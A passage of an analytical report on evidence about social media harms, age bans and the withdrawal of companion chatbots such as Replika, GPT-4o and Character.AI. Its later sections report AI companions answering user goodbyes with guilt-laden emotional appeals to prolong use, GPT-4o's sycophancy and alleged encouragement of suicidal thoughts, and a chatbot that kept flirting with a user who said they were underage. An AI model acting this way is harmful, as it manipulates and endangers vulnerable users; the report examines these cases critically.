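The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, however, concluded in a 2023 review that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health at the population level. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist, pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found that the average effect on mental health was indistinguishable from zero. A 2019 study of more than 350,000 adolescents found that digital technology use explained only 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, about as much as eating potatoes did, according to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*. More recently, researchers at the University of Manchester followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression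 a year later.

The correlation is more informative than the potato comparison. Explaining 0.4% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, the square root of 0.004. Teenagers whose use is one standard deviation above average therefore have wellbeing about 0.06 standard deviations lower on average, which is close to what the deactivation experiments found in adults. The 2019 result covered all digital technology, including television and homework, so it may hide a stronger link with particular apps. It is also a correlation, so it may not reflect any causal effect.

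Rausch and Haidt object that Ferguson's average mixes very different experiments, including some with breaks of only a few days. They think that short breaks can make people feel worse at first and that longer ones show a benefit. The four- and six-week studies fit that view, though Mercury's participants felt better after a single week. Averaging the studies is also less helpful when they measure different things. Ferguson's result is compatible with a small benefit from leaving.

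Both sides cite national trends. Depression among American teenagers rose during the years when smartphones spread. Meta points out that the share of 12- to 17-year-olds with a major depressive episode then fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, while social media use held steady or rose. That fall is hard to explain if use alone drives the trend. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and so much else changed in both periods that neither trend is strong evidence for either side.

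The New Mexico court went further than most scientists would by relying on an expert's estimate that one in ten of the state's children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. The expert used a survey from a single year and adjusted for the limited set of other causes it recorded. If unhappy children turn to social media for reasons the survey missed, his estimate is too high. Meta's expert criticised the estimate, but the judge found that the Meta expert's own analysis was incomplete, according to PPC Land (2026). A civil court has to decide on the available evidence, so it may find harm more likely than not when a scientist would want another study.

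The two sides are partly answering different questions. Social media could be unsafe for many children without having caused the national rise in depression. There is good evidence of direct harms, such as unwanted sexual advances, and fairly good evidence of a small average effect on adults' mood. The claim that social media caused most of the rise in depression among teenagers remains unproven.

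### What OpenAI published

OpenAI voluntarily published its research on emotional reliance. In March 2025, it and the MIT Media Lab released a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users.

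In OpenAI's trial, people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of dependence. Because they chose how long to chat, this doesn't show that chatting made them lonely. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem in their trial by fixing the length of conversations. OpenAI's trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it. In a companion study of nearly 40 million interactions, OpenAI found that emotional use was rare and concentrated in a small group.

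In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That was about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time. A trial of 981 typical users would include one or two of them. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

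Outsiders can't check these rates, because OpenAI chose the definitions and only it had access to the conversations. The rates also don't show whether the attachment came from ChatGPT's design or from lonely users' circumstances. But the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests before releasing future models, which would close a gap it had admitted after the April 2025 update. Publishing the rates makes that promise easier to check, because people can ask for the same figures next year.

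### The incentive not to know

A company that finds harm and keeps quiet may have to pay more than one that never looked. In many American cases, what a company knew affects whether it had to warn people and how heavily a jury may punish it. The New Mexico court, for example, held that Meta had knowingly designed harmful features, citing testimony about a 2018 internal report that called autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like".

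A company thinking only of money would run a study if

b > p × q × L

A company expects to lose money on a study if pqL is greater than b, where b is the study's value to the company after the cost of running it, p is the chance that it finds harm, q is the chance that such a finding reaches a court, and L is the extra liability from having known. Suppose a study is worth $10 million after costs and has a 50% chance of finding harm, and that such a finding would have a 20% chance of reaching a court and would then add $200 million in liability. The expected legal cost is $20 million, which is more than the study is worth, so the company doesn't run it.

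L depends on what the company does next. If it fixes the problem promptly, the study becomes evidence of care, and L may be close to zero. The company has most to fear from research when it expects a fix to cost more than it will pay. So the incentive to stay ignorant is strongest for harms tied to engagement, which are also the ones outsiders most need to understand. Ignorance isn't a complete defence, since plaintiffs can argue that the company should have known.

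The clearest example in the districts' brief dates from 2018, when the app Musical.ly was about to become TikTok and an employee suggested asking users about their level of education. A co-founder objected that if the Federal Trade Commission knew about the survey, it might want to see the results. The company removed every question that could reveal age. US law restricts what a service may do with data on children under 13, so learning that a user was ten would have obliged the company to act.

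At Meta, the evidence is more mixed. The brief refers to a "senior leadership-level legal escalation" before a 2023 study of 4,000 American teenagers, and one person disliked the study's catchy acronym because it would sound more interesting if it leaked. But Meta ran the study, and it also surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians in 2022 and 60,000 adults and teenagers in 12 countries in 2023, so the 2021 leak plainly didn't stop its research. The leak may have changed which questions staff asked and how they wrote up the answers, but that would be hard to detect. The districts allege that Meta never disclosed the results of the two 2023 studies, so there is clearer evidence that the pressure affected what Meta published than that it affected what Meta studied.

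Lawmakers could make internal safety research confidential, as many American states do with hospitals' reviews of their own mistakes. Companies would then have less reason to avoid studying harm, but users might never learn the results. The EU has instead given outsiders a way to request data from companies.

### Data access under EU law

Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to use the Digital Services Act to request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines. Researchers apply to a national regulator, usually in the country where the company has its European base. They must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern risks to the EU, such as harm to minors or to people's mental health. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a request. The company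 can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

The detailed rules list the results of A/B tests among the data that researchers may request. A researcher could ask for the results of past changes to a feed's weights and check whether the versions that raised engagement also raised complaints or late-night use. Companies would also have less reason to avoid analysing their own records, because an academic could do it instead.

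Companies have been slow to give researchers access even to public data. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. Meta also runs a voluntary pilot that shares teenagers' Instagram data with outside researchers if the teenagers and their parents agree. Families can withdraw their consent later. Asking permission protects privacy, but the teenagers with the worst experiences may be the least likely to give it.

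The law gives researchers access to data that a company already has, but it doesn't let them change anyone's feed to run their own experiments. A researcher could ask Meta for the records of Project Mercury's week-long pilots if European users took part, but not for results from the month-long study that was meant to follow, because Meta never ran it.

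## What social media users lose and do when access ends

People depend on social media in at least four ways, and losing access affects them differently in each case. Someone who opens Instagram at every bus stop has a habit, which fades with disuse. Someone who plans to scroll for ten minutes in bed and stays for an hour has a problem with self-control, and might be relieved if the app stopped working at eleven. A pupil whose classmates arrange everything on Snapchat depends on it for social ties. She would be cut off if she left alone, but would lose much less if the whole class left too. A potter who sells her bowls through TikTok depends on it for income, so she is worse off if everyone leaves, because her customers go too.

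### Habit and self-control

Economists have long explained addiction to cigarettes as a combination of habit and poor self-control. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) applies the same explanation to phones. In its model, using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow, and people use it more than they would have chosen in advance.

The model gives each person a stock of habit, s, which grows with use, x, and shrinks with time:

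next period's s = ρ × (s + x)

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5, half the effect of today's use survives into the next period, a quarter into the one after, and so on. The larger the stock, the more the person wants another minute. The model also includes temptation, γ, the extra value a minute of use seems to have at the moment of choosing. Without temptation, people would stick to their plans.

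Temptation and habit reinforce each other. Suppose temptation adds d minutes of use a day, and every minute of regular use builds enough habit to add another h minutes. If people ignore the effect of today's use on tomorrow's, the total is:

extra use = d + dh + dh² + … = d/(1 − h)

Allcott and his co-authors estimated that temptation alone adds 22 minutes a day, and that habit more than doubles this to 48. In this simplified version, h is therefore about 0.54.

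These estimates come from an experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. The participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered some of them, chosen at random, $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the six apps 56 minutes less a day, a drop of 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used them 19 minutes less a day in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less a day in the three weeks after that. If habit had played no part, their use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

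To measure self-control, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits on their own apps. Most could not immediately override a limit they had reached. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests that they found it hard to stop without it.

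The people in the bonus group knew about the payments three weeks ahead. Cutting down early would have weakened their habit and made the money easier to earn, but they hardly did so. Yet they correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. They apparently knew about their habit but didn't take it into account when using their phones.

Allcott and colleagues concluded from their model that self-control problems cause, on average, 31% of the use they measured. *Digital addiction*, a later summary for policymakers by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that these problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A limit that suits the second group would inconvenience the first.

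The 31% is an estimate of how much use self-control problems cause, and the experiment can't show how much of that is due to engagement-optimised feeds. It didn't change how any feed ranked posts, and people can also spend too long on a chronological feed or a news site. The participants were adult volunteers who joined early in the pandemic, and the researchers walked them through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective. But when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems increased.

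Another way to look for self-control problems is to count how often social media use conflicts with people's other goals. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites earlier research in which more than half of sessions conflicted with other important goals. This measure is looser, since someone who watches videos instead of washing up may have made the right choice.

### What people feel when they stop

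The studies that have looked for craving or distress in people who give up social media are small, and they have found mild symptoms or none. If social media were addictive in the way nicotine is, these symptoms should be strong.

In 2018, Stefan Stieger and David Lewetz asked 152 people to give up social media for a week and to answer short questions on their phones throughout the day. Craving and boredom rose slightly, participants felt more social pressure to be online, and 59% broke the rule at least once. Michael Wadsley and Niklas Ihssen ran a similar week-long study with 51 people in 2023 and found no increase in their desire to use social media. Good and bad moods both became less common. Both studies compared people only with their own earlier answers, so ordinary week-to-week changes could account for small differences.

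In a Norwegian experiment from 2018, researchers restricted smartphone use for some of 127 people for three days. Those people scored higher on a questionnaire about abstinence symptoms than the comparison group. But people also use phones for maps, photos and calls, so this is weak evidence about the effects of losing social media feeds.

The larger experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that withdrawal symptoms are mild at most. Participants who were paid to cut down, or who could set limits, reported less difficulty putting their phones down and less sleep lost to them. If cutting down had caused weeks of craving, we would expect at least some of those answers to get worse. Symptoms could still have been unpleasant in the first day or two. Most participants also cut down rather than stopping completely, which may be easier or harder depending on the person.

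The social pressure in Stieger and Lewetz's study suggests another reason people go back. They may feel restless because of something in the app, or because their friends are making plans there without them. The second cause would disappear if their friends stopped using the app too.

### The collective trap

People can find a product worth paying for even if they wish it didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They tested for it by asking American college students to put a price on access to TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake.

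*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,000 students. On average, TikTok users would have needed to be paid $55 to give up access for four weeks while everyone else on campus kept theirs. The figure fell to $39 when fewer people on campus were using TikTok. But users would have paid $24 on average to have TikTok switched off for the whole campus, including themselves.

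Some subtraction shows how the answers fit together. Take a campus where nobody has TikTok as zero, and treat the $39 as the value of access when everyone else has lost it, although the question described only a fall in numbers. The value of four weeks to an average user is then:

| | Other students keep TikTok | Other students lose TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| The student keeps TikTok | −$24 | +$39 |
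| The student loses TikTok | −$79 | $0 |

An economist who looked only at the left-hand column would see a student willing to pay $55 for TikTok and might conclude that it makes her $55 better off. Compared with a campus without TikTok, though, she is $24 worse off. She pays because leaving alone would be worse still:

amount paid to stay = benefit compared with no TikTok + cost of being the one left out

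$55 = −$24 + $79

The amount she would pay to stay is therefore $79 more than the benefit. A company can raise that amount by improving the product or by making life harder for people who don't have it, for example by hiding posts from anyone without an account.

Students can't easily fix this among themselves, because if they all agreed to delete TikTok, each would still value getting it back at $39 (right-hand column). They face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two companies that both push their feeds.

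People without TikTok also lose out from it. When Bursztyn and colleagues included non-users, the average amount students were willing to pay to close TikTok on campus rose from $24 to $43. Since non-users were a minority of the students, they must have been willing to pay an average of more than $62.

Fear of missing out was the students' most common explanation for using a platform they wanted everyone to lose. They also mentioned entertainment, information and addiction.

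It is unclear how far the result applies beyond a campus. Students live close together and share a social life, so being left out may hurt them more than it hurts a 50-year-old who watches cookery videos alone. The offer covered four weeks, and the students' friends elsewhere would have kept TikTok. A permanent national closure could bring a larger benefit, because users would have no friends still on TikTok, or a smaller one, because everyone might move to a similar app and end up in the same trap. The averages also include some people who would be sorry to see TikTok go.

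Even so, the experiment casts doubt on the usual estimates of what social media is worth. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20.3 billion a year, or $80 each. They point out that this doesn't make social media harmful overall, because individual platforms are estimated to be worth from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year to American consumers. But an estimate based on what people would have to be paid to quit while others stay counts the pain of being left out as a benefit of the product. We don't know how much of the $50 billion to $300 billion would remain after a correction like the one for TikTok, because nobody has run the campus experiment on a whole population.

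### Contact, information and income

Users lose some things even when everyone leaves. In the 2018 Facebook experiment described earlier, people who left for four weeks gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family, but they knew less about the news. For some users, a social network is also the cheapest way to reach relatives abroad. Before Australia banned under-16s from having social media accounts, one child told the country's online safety regulator that they would no longer be able to talk to anyone overseas. Another had a job where the staff used Snapchat to swap shifts.

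Given some warning, adults can replace most of what they lose with phone numbers and group chats. People they have met only through the service are harder to replace. A gay teenager in a small town, or someone with a rare illness, may have no one nearby to ask, and the people who understand may be strangers they know only by username. In a 2022 survey by the Pew Research Center, 67% of American teenagers said that social media made them feel they had people who could support them through tough times. Teenagers may overstate how much help they would get, but they are unlikely to all be wrong.

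Creators and small businesses have a different problem, because they can't take their followers with them. In December 2024, while trying to stop a US law that threatened to close it, TikTok told a court that a one-month shutdown would cost American small businesses more than $1 billion in revenue and almost two million creators nearly $300 million in earnings. That averages about $150 per creator. A typical creator would hardly notice, and most of the loss would fall on those who pay their rent this way.

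TikTok had a strong incentive to make those numbers large. They also leave out what people would have earned elsewhere in the same month. A customer who doesn't see a bowl on TikTok may buy one through Instagram, perhaps from the same potter. Much of the $1 billion would therefore have moved between businesses, though some would still have lost sales.

Creators can also lose income when a company keeps the service open and only changes its ranking objective. Friends can still find each other, but a creator whose videos depended on the old formula may suddenly lose most of her audience. Facebook's 2018 overhaul put publishers in this position. A company withdrawing a harmful objective should expect its most vocal opponents to include people who did well under it, some of whom will fairly object to the speed of the change.

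### Two shutdowns

The US law took effect on 19 January 2025. TikTok shut off access for its about 170 million American users the evening before and restored it around midday on the 19th, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement.

Half a day without access is too short to show much about habit or wellbeing, but what people did in the week before the deadline is more informative. Many Americans joined Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app also known as RedNote, which gained more than 700,000 new users in two days, a person close to the company told Reuters. Most had no friends there and couldn't read the menus. They were looking for another feed of short videos, and some were also mocking a law aimed at Chinese ownership. This is consistent with the law removing one supplier without reducing demand.

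TikTok predicted that a longer closure would have lasting effects, telling the court that a third of its American users would stop using the app if the ban lasted a month. The company again wanted the harm to look serious, but its prediction fits the habit model, in which three weeks of lower use left people using their apps less for at least six weeks afterwards.

A much longer test began in May 2017, when Ukraine's government ordered internet providers to block VKontakte, a Russian social network that was among the most popular websites in Ukraine. Users could legally get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where a connection comes from. In 2022, the political scientist Yevgeniy Golovchenko found that activity on the site had still fallen sharply after the block, even among users with ties to Russia, who had the most reason to get around it.

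A block that anyone can evade may still work because of network effects. Switching on a VPN takes little effort, but there is little reason to do it if half of a user's friends haven't. Each person who gives up makes the site less useful to the rest. Golovchenko's study covers activity on only one network, so it doesn't show whether Ukrainians were happier or spent the same hours on Facebook. The ban was also a wartime measure against a hostile country, and some people may have left out of loyalty to Ukraine.

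### Australia's ban for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. The regulator considers ten platforms to be covered, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. The ban applies only to accounts, so a 12-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in.

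The fullest official evidence so far is the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), which follows 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the ban to March and April 2026.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the ban | About three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
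| Used messaging apps at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online games daily | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Thought children without social media were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

The headline that four in five children are still on social media comes from the second row. That figure makes the ban look weaker than it was, because it includes legal viewing without an account, mostly on YouTube. The first row is a better measure of whether companies followed the law, but the result is also weak. About 13% of the children went from having an account to having none, and most of those kept watching without one. Only 3% of the whole sample had given up both their accounts and the restricted platforms.

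Most children who kept an account needed no clever workaround. Half said a platform had not asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older. An age check had misjudged the age of 18%. Some 12% had used a trick such as make-up or someone else's identity card, 11% had help from a parent, and 7% had used a VPN. In *‘I went from 15 to 53’* (2026), a report by the news agency AAP published in The Queenslander, a 15-year-old said she got back into Instagram by scanning her mother's ID.

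The children used messaging apps and online games more often after the ban, which could mean they had moved their conversations there. But the rise in messaging could also reflect timing, because the first survey took place near the end of the school year and the second during term, when there is more to message about. Among girls, messaging increased while social media use stayed the same, so one did not simply replace the other. The children's use of AI chatbots did not change significantly.

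Sleep, self-esteem, distress and general wellbeing also stayed about the same. These results are weak evidence about whether leaving social media helps children, because so few left. Suppose losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.06 standard deviations, the effect found for adults who left Facebook in 2020. If 13% of children benefited, the sample's average would rise by less than 0.01. The smallest change in an average score that the eSafety Commissioner reported as significant was 0.09.

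Many of the losses that children feared had not happened either. Before the ban, 44% expected it to affect them badly, and three months later 20% said that it had. Some of that 20% found it harder to keep in touch or felt less connected. About 12% of children reported a benefit, and two-thirds noticed no effect. The sample included too few children from isolated groups to show whether they had lost more than others. A less expected drawback was that, among children who used social media, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose from 23% to 33%, so some children may find it harder to ask for help when something goes wrong.

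The last row of the table gives the most support to the idea of a collective trap. Fewer children felt that those without social media were missing out, even though most of their friends still used it. Publicity about the ban could explain this as well as a real change in their friends' habits. One child aged 10 to 12 was a little sad about the ban but said it "took the pressure off having what everyone else has".

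Independent studies also found small effects. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the ban and three months after it began. According to the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026), many still had their own accounts or used shared ones. Daily use didn't change among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose by 9% among those aged 16 or over, according to Central FM's *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference*.

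The older teenagers are a useful comparison group because the ban didn't apply to them. If their use was rising anyway, the ban may have reduced use among 14- and 15-year-olds by more than the nine-point fall suggests. But if the three age groups were similar in size, each had only about 136 people, and chance could move any of these percentages by about eight points. The comparison is a reason to wait for a bigger study before calling the ban a failure.

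The ban's effect hadn't grown much by the middle of the year. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a July survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Since the ban began, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one, so at least 26 had lost one account and still had another. The respondents' daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024.

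Meta told AAP that it had removed access to 1.5 million Facebook and Instagram profiles by the end of November 2026. Australia has about two million children aged 10 to 15, and in the official survey 22% of them had an active Instagram account before the ban and 12% had one on Facebook. If each child had one account per app, that would be about 680,000 accounts, less than half the number Meta reported. Meta must have removed many spare, disused or newly created accounts, or some belonging to people outside that age range, so the number of removed profiles is a poor guide to how many children have left.

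Australia's ban has so far been weaker than Ukraine's block in one important way. Ukraine's internet providers cut off everyone at once, so a user who stayed on VKontakte soon had less company there. In Australia, the platforms' owners removed accounts one at a time and missed most of them. This left many children without the app while their friends still had it, which Bursztyn and colleagues found to be the worst of the four positions.

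By December 2026 the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over their enforcement of the ban. It had also issued the first penalty under the new regime, fining TikTok A$364,000 for allegedly withholding documents. It planned to survey the children again in November and December. Its evaluation includes records from some participants' phones, which should show how much time they spend on these apps, since children who aren't supposed to have an account may not always admit to using one.

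## What happened when companion-like chatbots were withdrawn

Losing a social network hurts less when friends lose it too, but someone who confides in a chatbot gets no such relief, because nobody else was in the conversation. People who leave one video feed can also find similar videos on another, whereas someone attached to a chatbot is attached to one personality, with its own way of joking or giving comfort. The company can change that personality overnight by editing the chatbot's instructions or replacing the model, while keeping the same name and picture.

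In one respect, chatbots are easier to withdraw than social networks, which are little use without a crowd. A chatbot works as well for a thousand people as for a hundred million, so a company can keep an old version for some users and not others, for as long as it is willing to pay for the computing.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps make it harder to leave even a single conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. On the three services they studied, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones. A farewell is a sign, which feeds don't get, that the user is about to leave, and it comes while the software can still reply.

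The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, including Replika, Character.AI and Chai. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged a few messages with each companion and said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion answered with an emotional appeal, such as "You're leaving already?" or an offer to show the user a selfie. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, replies like these increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People usually write little after saying goodbye, so this increase may still amount to only a few messages. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

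The audit can't show that anyone at these companies designed the replies. A scoring model like Chai's, which ranks replies higher if they get an answer, could produce them without anyone intending it. The replies may not be good for business, since participants who received them were more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others. De Freitas and colleagues found that participants reacted worst to needy or coercive language. A company could remove replies of this kind first, because few users would miss them.

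### Replika in 2023

Replika's users lost something they valued much more. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Replika had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role play worldwide, so companions that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject".

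Users didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last. Some wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika let people who had joined before February switch back to their old companions.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared posts in Replika's online community before and after the update. It found reactions like those of people who have lost a partner, including mourning and worse mental health. Active users surveyed for the paper said they felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend and expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology.

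The 101 people in the survey on closeness came from Reddit forums about Replika, where the most attached users are likely to gather, and upset people have more reason to post than contented ones. The study is good evidence that the change hurt some people badly, but we can't use it to estimate what share of the app's roughly 2.5 million active users were badly hurt.

The researchers explain this as "identity discontinuity", meaning that users felt the companion they knew had gone, even though the app still worked. They expected a colder tone to have a similar effect, and perhaps even a new feature if it spoiled the relationship. They also cite research in which people relied more on character than on memories to judge whether someone was still the same person. If the same is true of chatbots, letting users export their chats preserves the memories but not the character, which matters more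 to them.

The regulator was worried about children in Italy, but Replika removed the feature for adults everywhere. Many of them had paid for it, at $19.99 a month or $299.99 for a lifetime subscription, so Replika had both commercial and humane reasons to restore it.

### The first removal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made a similar mistake with a far larger product when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. OpenAI had not sold GPT-4o as a companion, but some people used it as one. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had found the old model "like a friend of my heart" and cried all morning after losing it. OpenAI partly restored it within 24 hours, according to NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?*, by letting paying users choose it again.

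Many of the people who protested the withdrawal of GPT-4o had lost a tool rather than a friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from #Keep4o, the campaign to save the model. About 27% expressed some kind of personal attachment. Other users had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it, and one called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Many of them wanted a choice, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

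Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, alleging that the model had contributed to suicides and delusions. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death. It faced these lawsuits while other customers were begging it to keep the model.

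### The second removal

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o and several other old models from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It explained that it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. Since then, it had given its newer models more personality and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. OpenAI didn't mention the lawsuits or the model's sycophancy in the announcement, so we don't know how much either influenced the decision.

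The 0.1% figure makes the loss sound smaller than it was. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 800,000 people, though the number is lower if OpenAI meant 0.1% of daily users. Someone who talked to GPT-4o once a week would also be counted on only one day in seven. Most users couldn't choose the model because they didn't pay. If one user in 20 had a subscription, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

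A small share of users may also include many of the people who would suffer most from a withdrawal. OpenAI had estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. The two groups are not necessarily the same people, but a low average doesn't show that hardly anyone will be hurt.

The protesters had other objections. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,000 #Keep4o posts by theme. The largest group, 30%, was about people's experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI. Other posts were about users' rights, the length of notice and whether the replacements were ready.

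Many users called the newer models "cold" or "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, disputes that the newer ones had lost empathy. But a new model could be as kind as GPT-4o and still feel unfamiliar. The paper also mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, their protests are poor evidence of how much good the model did them. It would still be unfair to dismiss the protesters for that reason, since people also campaign for things that are good for them.

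OpenAI went ahead with removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, users kept their old conversations, but newer models would continue them. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the programming interface, and business and education customers could use it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April. Those customers therefore had nine weeks to replace their chatbots, while people who talked to GPT-4o at home had 15 days. The difference is hard to defend if grief is the main harm of losing a model, though it makes sense if the main problem is having to rebuild software.

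### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI, which offers chats with millions of user-created characters, withdrew its main product from one age group. In 2024 Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the parties settled the case in October 2026.

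On 29 October 2025, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit them to two hours a day, then reduce the limit over the following weeks. The company promised them alternatives, such as making videos and stories with the characters. To identify minors, it planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour and, if that and outside tools failed, to ask for face scans or identity documents.

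The average active user spent about two hours a day on the app, according to a later court filing. If teenagers were similar, the two-hour limit affected only the heavier users at first. Many teenagers were nevertheless unhappy as the deadline approached, Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*.

Some users thought the company had removed too much. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* includes accounts from people who supported stronger protection for minors but pointed out that many teenagers used companions for comfort and creativity. They wanted the company to restrict only sexual content. But another user described a chatbot that kept flirting after being told the user was underage, which is a reason not to rely on a content filter. A third user had stopped using the platform when it asked for a face scan. *Restoration,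 Exploration and Transformation* (2026) also describes age checks so weak that young people could sign up with a false age.

Use of Character.AI shows little sign of an immediate fall. DemandSage, which compiles estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb, lists 185.5 million visits to the website in October 2025, 181.2 million in November and 194.4 million in January. These rough figures leave out the mobile app, and new adult users may have offset the loss of teenagers. Minors made up only about 10% of roughly 20 million monthly users when the company announced the change, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company had already lost much of its under-18 audience because of earlier protections, its chief executive said in remarks carried by Business Ghana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

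By October 2026, the company was reporting about 12 million monthly users. If that figure is comparable to the earlier total, it had lost about 8 million, roughly four times the number of minors it had counted. Adults had other reasons to leave. 404 Media's *'Lobotomized'* describes a revolt over adverts, usage limits and a smaller choice of models.

### Did the restriction bankrupt the company?

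Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after it stopped minors from chatting with its bots. Chapter 11 is a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or sale. The company's accounts don't support the conclusion that protecting children ruined the business, despite the timing.

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports figures from the new chief executive's sworn declaration. Monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, when subscriptions brought in another $2.8 million. Total monthly revenue therefore reached its peak of $5.3 million nine months after the deadline for removing minors, but the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

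Computing was Character.AI's biggest cost, at $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays figures first reported by 404 Media. That is about $7 million a month, more than the company earned in its best month. The chief executive wrote that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times".

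If the company had let minors stay and they had made up 10% of its revenue, it would have earned about $0.6 million more in August 2026, less than a tenth of its monthly loss. The net gain would have been smaller, because minors would also have used computing power.

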